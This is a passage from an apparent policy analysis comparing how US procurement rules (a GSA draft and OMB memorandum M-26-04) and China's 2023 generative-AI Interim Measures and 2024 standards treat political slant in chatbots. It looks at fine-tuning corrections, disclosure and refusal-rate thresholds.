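A more basic objection is that correcting an accidental slant is itself an intentional choice about political output. Suppose the vendor leaves the chatbot's rent-cap slant alone because it came from web text. The ban doesn't apply, since the vendor has made no deliberate decision about rents. If it instead fine-tunes the model to call rent caps fair and harmful equally often, it has chosen that result on purpose. A critic who thinks the evidence supports rent caps could say the vendor has encoded an ideological judgment that both sides deserve equal weight. Taken literally, the rule could make correcting a slant riskier for the vendor than leaving it.

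GSA's June draft banned intentionally embedding bias through fine-tuning, but it also required contractors to keep improving their "detection and mitigation" of bias. A contractor that used fine-tuning to mitigate bias could have faced a complaint under the ban.

One reply is that presenting several views isn't a *partisan* judgment, so the ban doesn't apply to it. This is convincing for questions such as rent caps, but less convincing when people disagree about whether a question is open at all. A developer that trained a model to present both sides on climate change would be making a political choice, and sceptics would say the same of a developer that trained it not to.

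OMB evidently expects developers to work on bias, since its list of possible requests includes continuous testing to protect a model against biased outputs. It would be odd to punish developers for acting on the results. But the memorandum doesn't explicitly protect good-faith repairs, so a vendor has to trust that the next contracting officer, possibly under another administration, will also read it as allowing such repairs.

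Disclosure offers better protection. A developer could publish its training target, the data it used and the model's scores before and after, so that a buyer could judge whether the change corrected an existing bias. A partisan developer could also openly declare its slant. The agency would then have to decide whether the model was still a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool, and therefore what "neutral" means. The ban can expose hidden choices without giving developers a standard for making them.

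The objection doesn't show that the rule has stopped anyone from correcting a model. Developers have other reasons to correct their models, including customer complaints and the truth-seeking principle, which requires them to correct factual errors whatever their origin. The rule probably discourages correction most when a slant concerns a question of value, because the developer can't defend the change by citing a fact.

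### China's rules for generative AI

China's main rules don't have this problem, because they prescribe a political result. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including those from private companies. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values". It prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity, as well as material such as terrorist propaganda and pornography. It makes no exception for content a user requests or a slant the developer discloses.

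The Measures also regulate how companies build models. Article 7 requires lawful sources of training data and effective steps to improve the data's truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. Article 8 requires clear rules for the people who label data, and checks on the quality of their work. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment under Article 17.

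A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee sets numerical thresholds for these duties. Developers should not collect data from a source if more than 5 per cent of its material is illegal or harmful, which includes content that violates core socialist values. In tests, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, so a company can't pass by refusing to discuss politics. This gives developers a reason to train models to give acceptable answers instead of refusing, which would fit the shift towards reframing in newer Qwen models.

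Under these rules, slant from any of the four causes matters only if the resulting content is forbidden. A provider whose model criticises the party because of web text has to correct it, just as if an employee had written the criticism into a prompt. The provider gains little from not looking for slant, since it has to test its model before launch. Correcting the model can't count against the provider either, because the government has already decided the direction of the correction.

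The American order gives officials much less power over private companies, and it has no equivalent of Article 4's list of forbidden political content. Both countries' rules matter when an American agency considers a model that its developer trained to comply with Chinese law. That training intentionally encodes political judgments, so the American ban would apply unless users could readily see those judgments. M-26-04 lets the agency ask a vendor about changes made for a foreign government's rules. If the agency downloads an open-weight model under a free licence, there may be no vendor to ask. The memorandum exempts such models from its requirements and only recommends that agencies check them against the two principles before use.
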